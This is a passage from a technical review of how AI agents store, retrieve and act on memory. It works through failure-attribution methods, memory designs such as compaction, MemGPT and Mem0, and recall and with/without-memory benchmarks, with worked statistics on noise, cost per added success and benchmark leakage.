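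Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, ignore the text altogether and use the probabilities the model gave to each token. They want to know whether a failed problem needs another attempt or a different kind of help. Another attempt may happen to pick a less likely token, but it cannot change which token the model prefers. Mixing in the scores of an earlier version of the model, from before its reasoning training, can do so. If the trained model gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1 and the earlier version gives them 0 and 4, a 70:30 mix gives

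0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9,

so the second token becomes the favourite.

The method uses the failed attempts to decide what to change. If the two versions disagree throughout the trace, it mixes their scores everywhere. If their disagreement is concentrated at one point, it mixes them only there. If other tokens have a substantial probability at the worst point, it makes the choice there more random.

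Across 1,423 failed problems, this rule rescued 37.3 per cent and retrying rescued 37.2. On a subset of 528 problems, the rule rescued 28.5 per cent, compared with 16.3 for retrying. However, the researchers defined this subset as the problems where retrying usually failed and some other intervention worked better, which they could know only after trying all the interventions. On the remaining problems, the rule did worse than retrying. The probabilities therefore seem to contain information about which failures are fixable that a person could not see by reading the trace, but developers cannot yet use it to improve overall results.

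### Whether there is one decisive step

All the attribution scores above assume that the label is right, but experts often disagree about it. In TraceElephant, annotators with the full record first labelled the runs independently, then settled uncertain cases by discussion. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A method that names a different step from the label may therefore match an annotator's initial answer. Who&When Pro allows for this in some runs by accepting several answers.

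Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. In TraceElephant, a mistake is not decisive while another agent is still responsible for catching it. If the planner in the payment run were responsible for checking amounts, the decisive step in TraceElephant would be step 8, when the planner passed on the wrong total. Under the definition Jin and colleagues use, it would still be step 3. A method that gave the same answer on both benchmarks could score well on one and badly on the other.

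Some runs have no single decisive step. Suppose the reader had also supplied an old account number at step 7. Correcting only the total would still send the payment to the wrong account, and correcting only the account number would still send too little. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome, here steps 3 and 7. But they evaluate their method on Who&When, which has only one labelled step per run.

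Rerunning a system from a corrected step would show what happens after the correction, which otherwise has to be judged. TraceElephant supplies a working copy of each system for this purpose. When Chen and colleagues let their agent test its candidate steps by rerunning the system, average step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Worked out system by system, that is a rise from 67 to 73 correct answers out of 220, a gain of only six.

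A single rerun can easily mislead, because agents vary from one run to the next. If someone corrects the total at step 3 and the payment goes through, the planner might have noticed the wrong currency this time anyway. A fair test would also rerun the later steps with the wrong total left in place. Suppose the payment succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the right total and 40 per cent with the wrong one. By the same formula as for the company's trial of its two harnesses, detecting that difference would take about 11 reruns of each kind:

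(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.4)² ≈ 10.3.

Testing all ten steps this way would take about 220 reruns, and each would need a resettable copy of the payment system.

Reruns can show which corrections would have prevented a failure, but not which one someone should have made. In the week of invoices, the agent could have counted the rows on day two, or the database could have returned a warning that it had cut the table short. Either change would probably have prevented the false credit. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's own actions as candidates, so their method would have to attribute the failure to the agent even if the fault was in the database. If an investigator had only the log from day five, when the agent read the false total from a note in memory, the decisive step would not be in the log.

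## Memory designs and the recall benchmarks that score them

When an investigator finds a false note in an agent's memory, the memory's design affects how much they can learn about where the note came from and what it replaced. The design also determines how much useful information survives to later steps.

Du writes the loop of writing, managing and reading as two equations. At step *t*, an agent with memory M(t) and goals g(t) receives an input x(t), acts, and updates its memory:

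a(t) = π(x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t))

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t))

R reads entries from the store, and π is the model, which chooses the action a(t). U writes to the store and manages it, using the action, the environment's response o(t) and any reward r(t). Designs differ mainly in R and U, and in what controls them. The controller may be a fixed rule in the harness, a model that chooses when to call memory tools, or a model trained to manage its own store.

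### Summarising when the window fills

Long-running agents most often use compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes as a routine part of long jobs. It has three steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history and pauses the agent when they reach a threshold. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), this is usually 90 to 95 per cent of the context window.
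2. A model reads the history and writes a summary of progress so far.
3. The agent continues in a fresh context that starts with the summary. Some harnesses also carry over recent turns or open files word for word.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way and afterwards warns the user that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Each summary condenses the one before it, so losses compound. If a detail had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving three (0.8³) and an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten.

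Compaction can also lose recent material. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that a summary may compress the agent's latest findings as heavily as its oldest, so the agent has to rediscover the recent ones.

In *CliffCompaction* (2026), the harness follows a rule to shorten the longest items, mostly tool calls and their outputs, and discards the previous compacted block instead of condensing it again. This prevents a model from distorting the history, but the invoice agent's table would be among the first things cut. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to compact its history when it finishes a stage of work.

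A person can't check a summary without the original, because the compacted context alone does not reveal errors, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes. One coding agent in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) has the model check after each summary whether anything critical was lost. A reviewer needs the harness to do something simpler and save the full transcript before compacting it.

### Tiers that the model pages in and out

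*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small main memory and its large disk. Its context window holds fixed instructions, working notes and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, one store holds past messages and another holds anything else the model saves.

1. The harness copies every message to the outside store as it arrives.
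2. When the window is about 70 per cent full, the harness warns the model, which can then save important information to its notes or the second store.
3. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of messages from the queue and adds their content to a running summary.
4. If the model later needs an old message, it calls a search function, and the harness puts the results back in the queue.

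The messages survive in full, so a person can read everything that was once in the agent's context. The agent may still fail to use them if it doesn't realise there is something to search for. Du points out that such failures are usually silent. The agent gives a slightly worse response, and only a log of its memory operations would show why.

GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent of questions about five earlier conversations correctly when it had only a summary of them, and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. This is better evidence of how much the summary lost than of the value of MemGPT's paging. The conversations had roughly a dozen messages each, or about 60 in all, and Packer and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's context window could hold about 140. A baseline that gave the model all five conversations would have been harder to beat.

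MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes successors such as HiAgent, which groups memories by subgoal. Many coding agents now use a simpler design and keep their notes in text files. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces these files to the principle that an agent should manage its own memory. They are probably the easiest form of memory to inspect, because a person can open and correct them.

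### Scored retrieval

Once a store outgrows the window, something has to choose which entries to deliver. *Generative Agents* (2023) simulated a small town whose characters each kept a list of everything they observed. Before a character acted, the harness scored every entry on its list:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the harness last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a model gives each new entry. Relevance is how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation, measured by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The harness then rescales each measure so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score.

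Suppose the invoice agent searches its memory on day five for the supplier's March total, and the store holds three other entries. The arrows show the effect of rescaling.

| Entry | Hours since retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the rows before trusting any total" | 96 | 0.618 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 1.67 |
| "Opened this supplier's March statement" | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.70 → 1 | 2.00 |
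| "Supplier changed banks in February" | 48 | 0.786 → 0.45 | 6 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0 | 1.02 |

If the window has room for only one of them, the harness delivers the trivial record of opening a statement, and the agent doesn't see the rule that might have exposed the false total.

This result depends on the rescaling. If importance were divided by ten instead and nothing else changed, the rule would outscore the trivial record by 2.12 to 1.90. Rescaling stretches the gap between the highest and lowest scores on each measure to 1, however small it was. If the newest entry were one hour old and the oldest five, their recency scores would still be 1 and 0. Retrieving an entry also resets its age, so the trivial record would start the next search with a renewed advantage while the rule continued to age.

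The design deletes nothing, but an entry that never ranks high enough has no effect. A person can read the whole list and, if the harness logs the scores, work out why an entry ranked low. Ranking by relevance doesn't filter out old information. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that outdated knowledge can fail without any sign because it still looks relevant. For example, a supplier's old account number matches a search for its bank details just as closely as the new one does.

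The characters also drew conclusions from their observations. When the importance scores of recent events totaled more than 150, a model generated questions about the latest 100 entries and wrote conclusions that cited specific entries. A reviewer can trace these citations back to the original observations. Du considers this a useful safeguard but warns that the cited entries may be unrepresentative.

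### Written lessons from past attempts

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents learn from failure without any change to their weights. After a failed attempt, a model reads the trajectory and the result, then writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The harness adds this lesson to the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping only the last one to three lessons. With this method, an agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over repeated trials.

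Those agents retried the same task each time, so a lesson could be as narrow as which drawer to open. Newer agents look for lessons that carry over to other tasks. Luo and colleagues describe a progression from storing whole trajectories, to reflecting on single ones, to extracting general rules from many similar ones. ExpeL, for example, finds rules of thumb by comparing successful and failed attempts. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores working code for skills it has mastered.

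Making a lesson more general discards some of the circumstances in which it held. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a certain kind of call to a service always fails, so it stops making the call and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Drawing a lesson also depends on finding the decisive step, which even specialised methods often miss. A person can read a lesson easily but needs the trajectory behind it to judge whether it is right.

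### Extracted facts and graphs

Instead of whole messages, a memory can store short facts. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a system of this kind that their company develops:

1. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and lists facts worth keeping.
2. For each new fact, the harness finds the ten most similar facts in the store.
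3. The model compares them and chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

A second version stores facts as a graph of entities and relationships, such as "Alice, lives in, San Francisco". When new information contradicts a relationship, this version marks the old one as invalid but keeps it, so a reviewer can see what the store used to contain. In the first version, a deleted fact is gone unless the harness logs the deletion.

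When a model extracts entries for a memory store, anything it leaves out is lost, including doubts and context. The entry "March total €41,200" looks the same whether the agent added up a complete table or a truncated one, so an entry is easy to read but hard to verify unless it points to its source.

Some newer systems train the model to manage its own memory store. Du describes one, Agentic Memory, that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. The model learned to summarise before its context window filled up and to discard entries that added nothing new. Du warns that such a model might also learn to discard information that matters for safety, and that its choice of a particular operation is hard to explain.

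### Memory held in weights

A system can also store new information in the model itself. It turns the information into training examples and adjusts the weights, or a small module added to them, to make the model more likely to reproduce it. The model can then use the information without searching for it.

Information stored in a model's weights usually loses its source and date. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares memory types and rates memory held inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion. An investigator can't look up a user's birthday in the weights, for example. They can ask the model, but they have no stored entry to check its answer against.

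Correcting a memory stored in a model's weights is also difficult. Tutek and colleagues only partly erased the sentences they trained models to unlearn. If the invoice agent had learned the €41,200 figure through its weights, the company could trace the error only with a separate log of every training example. Du reports that, for these reasons, most agents in use keep their memory outside the weights.

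### What the recall benchmarks ask

In a recall benchmark, a system receives a long history and then answers questions whose correct answers are known. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares the main benchmarks, and the table combines its figures with descriptions from other papers.

| Benchmark | History | Tokens | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Chats between two people | About 16,000 to 26,000 | Single facts, facts spread over several sessions, timing |
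| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant | 115,000 to 1.5 million | Facts, preferences, changed facts, timing, combining sessions |
| BEAM | Chats with an assistant | 124,000 to 10 million | Facts, changes over time, false premises |
| MemoryAgentBench | Mixed texts, delivered in instalments | 285,000 on average | Retrieval, learning from the history, overall understanding, selective forgetting |

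According to Du, no system does well on all four abilities that MemoryAgentBench tests, and most do badly at selective forgetting, which means dropping outdated information.

LoCoMo is short enough for current models to read in full, so it is a weak test of whether they need a memory. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on ten LoCoMo conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to answer and an LLM judge to grade.

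| What the model received | Correct | Tokens delivered | Slowest 5% of responses took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 72.9% | 26,031 | 17.1 s |
| Mem0, graph version | 68.4% | 3,616 | 2.6 s |
| Mem0, plain facts | 66.9% | 1,764 | 1.4 s |
| Two best-matching chunks, best chunk size | 61.0% | up to 512 | 1.9 s |

Answering from the extracted facts was faster and cheaper than answering from the full conversation, but less accurate. The facts beat raw chunks, but Chhikara and colleagues never retrieved more than two chunks, so the best-scoring chunk setup supplied far fewer tokens than either version of Mem0. The researchers also left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because these had no reference answers, so the scores don't show whether a system would invent a memory when it has none.

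### Forgetting without losing answers

LongMemEval's histories are long enough that a memory system has to select from them. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used the benchmark to test whether a system can forget most of its history without harm. The study's system processes conversations in order, removes near-duplicates, and discards less valuable entries until the store fits a token limit.

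On histories of 475 sessions, searching the raw record gave 71.2 per cent correct answers, and a store limited to 200,000 tokens gave 70.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues put the longest histories at about 1.5 million tokens. If these histories were that long, the store kept roughly an eighth of the record. Accuracy fell to 65.6 per cent when the limit was 115,000 tokens, 49.2 per cent at 50,000 and 38.8 per cent at 25,000.

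Kerestecioglu and colleagues describe the first two results as matching because their confidence intervals overlap. But if we treat the two scores as independent, the intervals are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5. The comparison also favoured the smaller store, from which the model received 35 entries per question instead of 10. On the other hand, LongMemEval's histories contain little repetition, so a method that mainly removes duplicates had few to remove.

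In a separate test on software issue reports, the system cut the store by 58 per cent. By the study's measure, 97.2 per cent of its decisions about what to keep were right, compared with 75.4 per cent for keeping everything. The task was to predict which events later activity would refer to, and did not include answering questions.

The clearest result came from merging groups of similar messages into summaries, which reduced accuracy from 78.4 per cent with raw search to 48.4 per cent on shorter histories of about 50 sessions. Removing duplicates reduced it only to 76.8 per cent. This is a reason for caution about condensing memories, but the merges followed fixed rules, and a language model might write better summaries.

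Adding the current date and the date of each retrieved entry to the prompt raised accuracy by about 10 points, a larger effect than most of the memory settings had.

### Questions about an agent's experience

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a memory could make an agent as useful as an experienced colleague. Their histories record successful and failed runs by web agents on shopping, forum and office sites. The 451 questions cover page layouts, how actions change a page, the steps of common tasks, recurring problems, and assumptions that don't hold on a particular site. Many can be answered only from failed runs. The smaller version has 100 trajectories and about 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 trajectories and 115 million tokens.

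A memory system receives the trajectories one at a time, then a question, and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. For every system, Qwen3.5-9B reads this evidence and writes the answer, so no system can score higher just by using a stronger model to answer.

| Memory system | Correct, smaller version | Correct, larger version | Time per question, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 s |
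| Search of trajectory excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| Search of excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.3 s |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 s |
| Codex searching raw files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 186 s |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 140 s |

Wu and colleagues designed both AgentRunbook systems. AgentRunbook-R searches separate collections of excerpts, events and notes. AgentRunbook-C saves the trajectories as ordinary files and gives Codex instructions, an index and a search script. On the larger version of the benchmark, AgentRunbook-C leads plain Codex by only about six questions.

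The systems based on Codex did best, but the reason is uncertain. They used GPT-5.4-mini with a high level of reasoning to find the evidence, while the search systems used the much smaller Qwen model. The fixed reader does not remove this advantage, because AgentRunbook-C returns a short note with its evidence, and a strong model could write the answer in that note. Running AgentRunbook-R with GPT-5.4-mini would show how much the design itself contributes.

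Removing parts of AgentRunbook-R gives a better-controlled result. Its accuracy on the larger version fell from 57.0 to 33.5 per cent without the raw excerpts and to 49.9 per cent without the distilled notes, so the notes helped but could not replace the excerpts.

Questions about recurring problems, which come closest to testing whether a system learns from failure, remained difficult. On the smaller version, Codex answered 58.6 per cent of them correctly and AgentRunbook-C 48.3 per cent, though the percentages imply there were only 29 such questions. Even when Wu and colleagues gave the reader model the right excerpts together with notes, it answered only 48.4 per cent correctly, so much of the difficulty lies in applying the evidence.

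### Recall and action

A recall question indicates that there is something to remember and roughly what it is, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to work this out without that cue. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs a log from two sessions ago, but the question may more closely match another conversation about crashes. Du also reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo scored only 40 to 60 per cent on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

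LongMemEval-V2 narrows this gap by asking about work, but its reader still only answers questions and never operates a website. This avoids confusing poor memory with clumsy clicking, which could just as easily make a task fail. However, a high score shows only that the evidence was available to a model that knew what to look for.

If someone asked the invoice agent for its rule on checking totals, its search would probably find "Count the rows before trusting any total", because the question resembles the rule. But on day five the agent searched for a supplier's March total, and the search ranked a record of opening a statement above the rule.

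## Comparisons of agents with and without memory

On day five, the invoice agent's search failed to return the rule about counting rows. Even if the search had returned it, the agent might have ignored it. To find out what memory contributes, researchers give the same agent the same tasks with and without memory and compare its success rates.

### Tasks that need an earlier fact

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents tasks that an agent can complete only if it remembers something from an earlier session. For example, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay that amount in a later one. The tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Software checks that the needed fact appears nowhere in the later session's inputs or in the initial database, and it counts a success only if the agent makes the required change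 during that session. In early trials, some agents had paid the refund as soon as they learned the amount, and the later session was credited with the success.

The researchers published their hypotheses in advance. They ran a pilot of 9,940 sessions with GPT-4.1 mini, then 13,500 more sessions that also included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent had either no memory or one of five kinds: full transcripts of earlier sessions, excerpts retrieved by similarity of meaning, a summary rewritten after every session, a store of facts in which new values overwrite old ones, or both the fact store and retrieval.

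In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact. Agents with memory completed between 55 and 100 per cent of the easiest of these tasks. Because the tasks were designed to be impossible without memory, the comparison measures how well each memory system supplies a needed fact, but not how often ordinary work requires one.

The differences were larger when a fact changed between sessions, for example when the customer renegotiated the refund. The table gives the share of these tasks that agents completed, from the worst of the three subject areas to the best.

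| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten summary | 80–100% | 90–100% | 100% |
| Fact store | 90–93% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Retrieved excerpts | 37–70% | 45–70% | 30–95% |

Retrieval did worst because it can return an outdated value alongside the new one. In the pilot, adding retrieval to the fact store worsened performance on updated facts in all three subject areas, because retrieval brought back values the store had overwritten. Retrieval's results also varied by chance. On one set of customer-support tasks, the same retrieval memory scored 45, 90 and 75 per cent in three runs.

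Agents often failed to act on a fact they had received. In the pilot, retrieval delivered the latest value in 55 of the updated-fact tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those (55 per cent). Mishra and Mishra measured this by searching the agent's tool calls for the value. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the search on seven, judging in each that the agent had used the value, so the true rate of use may be somewhat higher.

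Memory was harmful when it contained outdated records. When the researchers planted such records at a rate of 30 per cent in the customer-support tasks, success rates fell by 25 percentage points for agents with the combined memory and by 20 points for agents with the fact store. The 20-point drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

An agent may also have a good reason not to act on a memory. Claude Opus 4.8, given full transcripts, completed only 75 per cent of the tasks that involved a renegotiated refund. It quoted the right amount but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying, because the only evidence for the new figure was the customer's word. A company might prefer this behaviour, but it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

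### Coding tasks with a real history

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests memory on 111 coding tasks, using records of agents' earlier work on the same software projects. The researchers kept a task only if a short lesson from that earlier work had helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solve it more often. Three other models then attempted each task four times without memory and four times with the top entry from each of four memory systems.

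In eleven of the twelve pairings of model and memory system, the agent did no better than without memory. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.0. Only one change, a loss with Mem0, had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, and one such result in twelve could easily be due to chance. The twelve comparisons also share three baselines, so they are not independent. The trial is good evidence that these systems didn't help much, but not that they did harm overall.

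Five other models gained only 0 to 4.5 points in success even from the lessons that had helped DeepSeek V4 Flash, and every interval included zero. An irrelevant passage of everyday sentences lowered success by 0.7 to 3.4 points in the three models that received it, so extra text alone does not explain the small gains.

The researchers examined 231 cases in which a model did worse with memory than without. Their rules classified 160 of these as cases where the memory system had delivered relevant history but had dropped the fix or buried it in a long transcript. In one task, a 334-line record from the A-MEM system led the agent to the wrong file, and its successes fell from four out of four to none. With a one-line record from Mem0, the agent still succeeded all four times. Two LLM judges often disagreed with the rules about the type of failure, but they also attributed most failures to the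 delivered record.

Memory hurt performance most on tasks that the model had solved in all four runs without it. *VibeMemBench* recommends delivering memory only when the model is likely to need it. This may be sensible, but part of the pattern is regression to the mean. A model that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of passing all four baseline runs (0.8⁴). It will then pass an average of 3.2 of the next four, and the drop will look like harm from memory even if memory had no effect. Likewise, tasks with unlucky baseline runs will seem to benefit from memory.

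In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by rerunning the agent without memory after choosing the tasks. They tested five memory systems with one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug fixes and other changes to Python projects. On 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed, it succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time without memory and up to 42.6 per cent with it. On 50 tasks that it had usually solved, it succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time without memory. With memory, it averaged 94.9 per cent when the history contained only related work and 93.5 per cent when the history also contained unrelated work, a difference of less than one task.

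These results are more favourable than those of *VibeMemBench*, which gave the agent a single entry before it started. *VibeMemBench* also tried giving one model up to five Mem0 entries, but this did not help.

On tasks the agent usually failed, memory of related history turned failures into successes in 11.7 per cent of comparisons and successes into failures in 7.1 per cent. Both figures include ordinary variation between runs. To isolate the harm from memory, Chen and colleagues read failed runs of tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. They found 115 failures in which a memory visibly shaped the bad decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old fix to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after identifying the file that needed changing.

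### The cost of an added success

A memory that helps may still cost too much. The cost per added success is

(cost per task with memory − cost per task without) / (success rate with memory − success rate without).

Suppose memory raises an agent's success rate from 60 to 63 per cent and adds two cents to the cost of each task. Over 100 tasks, the company pays an extra $2 for three more successes, or about 67 cents each. Memory is worthwhile if each added success is worth more than that to the company.

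The cost of each added success depends heavily on the size of the gain. It would be $2 if the true gain were one point and 40 cents if the gain were five points. If memory made no difference, spending more on it would add no successes. A company should therefore calculate the cost at both ends of the interval for the gain.

Mishra and Mishra include the memory's own model calls in the cost. On their easiest customer-support tasks, the fact store cost about 0.02 cents per added success and full transcripts about 0.08 cents. These figures count successes only on tasks that needed an earlier fact. If one task in ten needed an earlier fact and the memory ran on all ten, each added success would cost ten times as much.

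### Following what the agent does with a memory

Success rates do not show whether agents ignored their memories or whether useful and harmful ones cancelled out. *Delivered, Not Used* introduces a method called MemUse that examines each delivery in a recorded run:

1. A recorder saves exactly what the model received at each call and marks which text came from memory.
2. Software groups repeated copies of an entry that is still in the model's context, so that it does not count as new each time.
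3. The software sets a credit window for each entry. This contains the steps whose actions the entry could have influenced, starting when the agent receives it and ending when a later copy takes over or the run finishes.
4. An LLM judge compares the entry with everything else the agent could see and had already done, then rates whether it was relevant, accurate and new.
5. The judge looks for actions that used the entry and follows their consequences to the end of the run. It rates the effect as helpful, harmful, absent or undetermined.
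6. Software rejects the judgement if the judge has not read the necessary evidence. For example, the judge can't call an entry unused without reading every step in its credit window.
7. Fixed rules combine the ratings of entries delivered together. Any harmful entry makes the verdict negative, and otherwise any helpful entry makes it positive.

The comparison with earlier context matters most when an action matches the memory. Suppose the agent receives a note at step 6 that a function should wait between retries, and adds a delay at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the judge gives the note no credit. If it had only wondered whether a delay was needed, the note's influence is undetermined. If it had only looked at the code, the judge credits the note.

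The researchers applied MemUse to 8,000 runs, with four attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under each of four memory configurations. MemGovern supplies a fixed library of advice drawn from past software repairs. Mem0 stores facts from the agent's conversations, and TencentDB Agent Memory distils general principles and reusable procedures. Agents without memory solved 73.0 per cent of the tasks.

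| Memory | Tasks solved | Difference in points (95% interval) | Extra cost | Relevant entries unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 73.4% | +0.40 (−0.70 to 1.50) | 9% | 51% |
| Mem0, one store per project | 72.8% | −0.20 (−1.50 to 1.05) | 38% | 77% |
| Mem0, with a shared store available | 72.7% | −0.25 (−1.55 to 1.00) | 38% | 80% |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | −0.30 (−1.50 to 0.85) | 293% | 75% |

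MemGovern added about $0.0004 to the cost of each task, so its estimated gain of 0.4 points implies a cost of about 10 cents per added success. At the top of the interval, each added success would cost under 3 cents, but at the bottom the company would pay more and get more failures. The estimates for the other three are negative, so they have no cost per added success.

On average, between 72 and 99 per cent of the entries in a delivery from these memories were irrelevant. Agents also left most of the relevant entries unused, although 48 to 90 per cent of those unused entries contained new information.

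When agents acted on an entry, it usually helped. The judge found 714 such entries and rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. Accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness. Ten of the helpful entries made claims that the evidence contradicted, but they still helped, for instance because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause. Only three of the 16 harmful entries made such claims. Tasks the agent had failed produced 22 per cent of the helpful entries with a known origin.

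Helpful entries seldom changed the result of a task. Of the 383 runs that contained one and had a test result, 89 still failed. Another 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, so memory could do little to improve the result.

These ratings record what happened after an entry was delivered, but they do not measure whether the entry caused it. In the retry example, the judge credits the note even though a capable agent might have added the delay without it. An entry can also influence an agent without leaving a visible sign, and the judge would then rate it as unused. The researchers gave the judge a reference solution for each task but did not measure how well its ratings agreed with human ratings.

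### Noise on 500 tasks

A difference of 0.4 points on 500 tasks is two tasks. Between two runs without memory, an average of about 18 tasks went from solved to unsolved and about 18 from unsolved to solved. If each of those 36 changes were equally likely to go in either direction, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of √36 = 6 tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. Averaging four runs for each condition halves this to 0.6 points, so a 95 per cent interval is about ±1.2 points. This is close to the intervals in the table, all of which include zero.

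To give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.4 points, the standard deviation would have to be 0.4 / 2.8 ≈ 0.14 points, by the convention used for the company's trial of its two harnesses. That would take about (1.2 / 0.14)² ≈ 70 runs of all 500 tasks with memory and 70 without.

The real uncertainty may be larger, because these calculations treat the tasks as independent. When a memory grows during a run, one bad early note can affect many later tasks. The four runs without memory also ranged from 71.8 to 75.0 per cent, a wider spread than the calculation would predict.

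The judge's ratings are consistent with most of the changes being noise. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task it had failed in all four runs without memory. The judge found a helpful use of memory in only six of those runs.

### Leaks and other artefacts

A comparison also understates the value of memory if the agent can find the answers elsewhere, because there is then little left to improve. Chen and colleagues found that their agent solved 93 per cent of tasks without memory when it had unrestricted web access, because the original fixes are on public websites. When they forbade it to look up solutions and blocked the likely sources, it solved 73 per cent.

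Leaked information about the test tasks makes a memory look more useful than it is. Some of MemGovern's advice came from discussions of the same problems that agents must solve in SWE-bench Verified. One entry recommended the repair in the reference solution, and three others account for 7 of MemGovern's 84 helpful uses. Another summarised a repair that differed from the one the project eventually accepted, and did harm in all four runs. A fair test should use only memories that predate the task and exclude any that reveal its solution.

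In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) nearly credited their memory system with an advantage that came mostly from the rest of the agent's design. Their agent completed 89.3 per cent of tasks with memory, compared with 80.4 per cent for an agent using a rival system, ACE. But the two agents had different prompts and examples, and without memory they completed 79.8 and 72.0 per cent respectively. Memory therefore added 9.5 percentage points for their agent and 8.4 for the ACE agent.

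Software faults can make a memory seem useless. An early evaluation of the same memory in an IBM product found no significant effect on 50 tasks, but the researchers later found that a fault had stopped it from saving anything new. In another of their experiments, the harness suppressed an error returned by a model provider, so every task failed after one call while the log looked normal. The researchers now check that the memory grows and that each task involves a minimum number of model calls.

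### How many lessons to keep

Jayaram and colleagues had models learn from their own past work on AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in personal apps. After each run, the model wrote one to three short lessons. It then merged lessons that gave equivalent advice into guidelines, each with a count of the lessons it combined. The researchers tested the results on 168 new tasks.

| Guidelines given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks completed |
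|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| 12 | 82.7% |
| 19 | 83.9% |
| 47 | 85.7% |
| 191 | 89.3% |

The 12 guidelines came from an early version of the method, which was meant to produce a small set of highly relevant rules. They read well but left out most of the useful advice. In the full set of 191 guidelines, 144 were each based on a single lesson, so a summary that kept only recurring advice would have discarded them.

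Increasing the number of guidelines from 0 to 47 took about 0.7 million tokens per added success, while increasing it from 47 to 191 took about 2.1 million.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9 per cent of tasks without memory, 51.2 per cent with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4 per cent with a selection of about 29. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, with weaker models needing less. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that memory helps. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of DeepSeek. By the same reasoning as before, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √32 ≈ 5.7 tasks, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11. DeepSeek gained 16 tasks with memory, but on gpt-oss-120b the smaller selection beat the full set by only seven. The researchers had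 also tried four configurations on the test tasks, and picking the best of several tends to exaggerate its lead.

There is some further evidence that a strong model benefits from a full set of guidelines. With a different agent and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, completion averaged over two runs per condition was 87.8 per cent without memory, 88.4 per cent with 29 guidelines and 93.2 per cent with 164.

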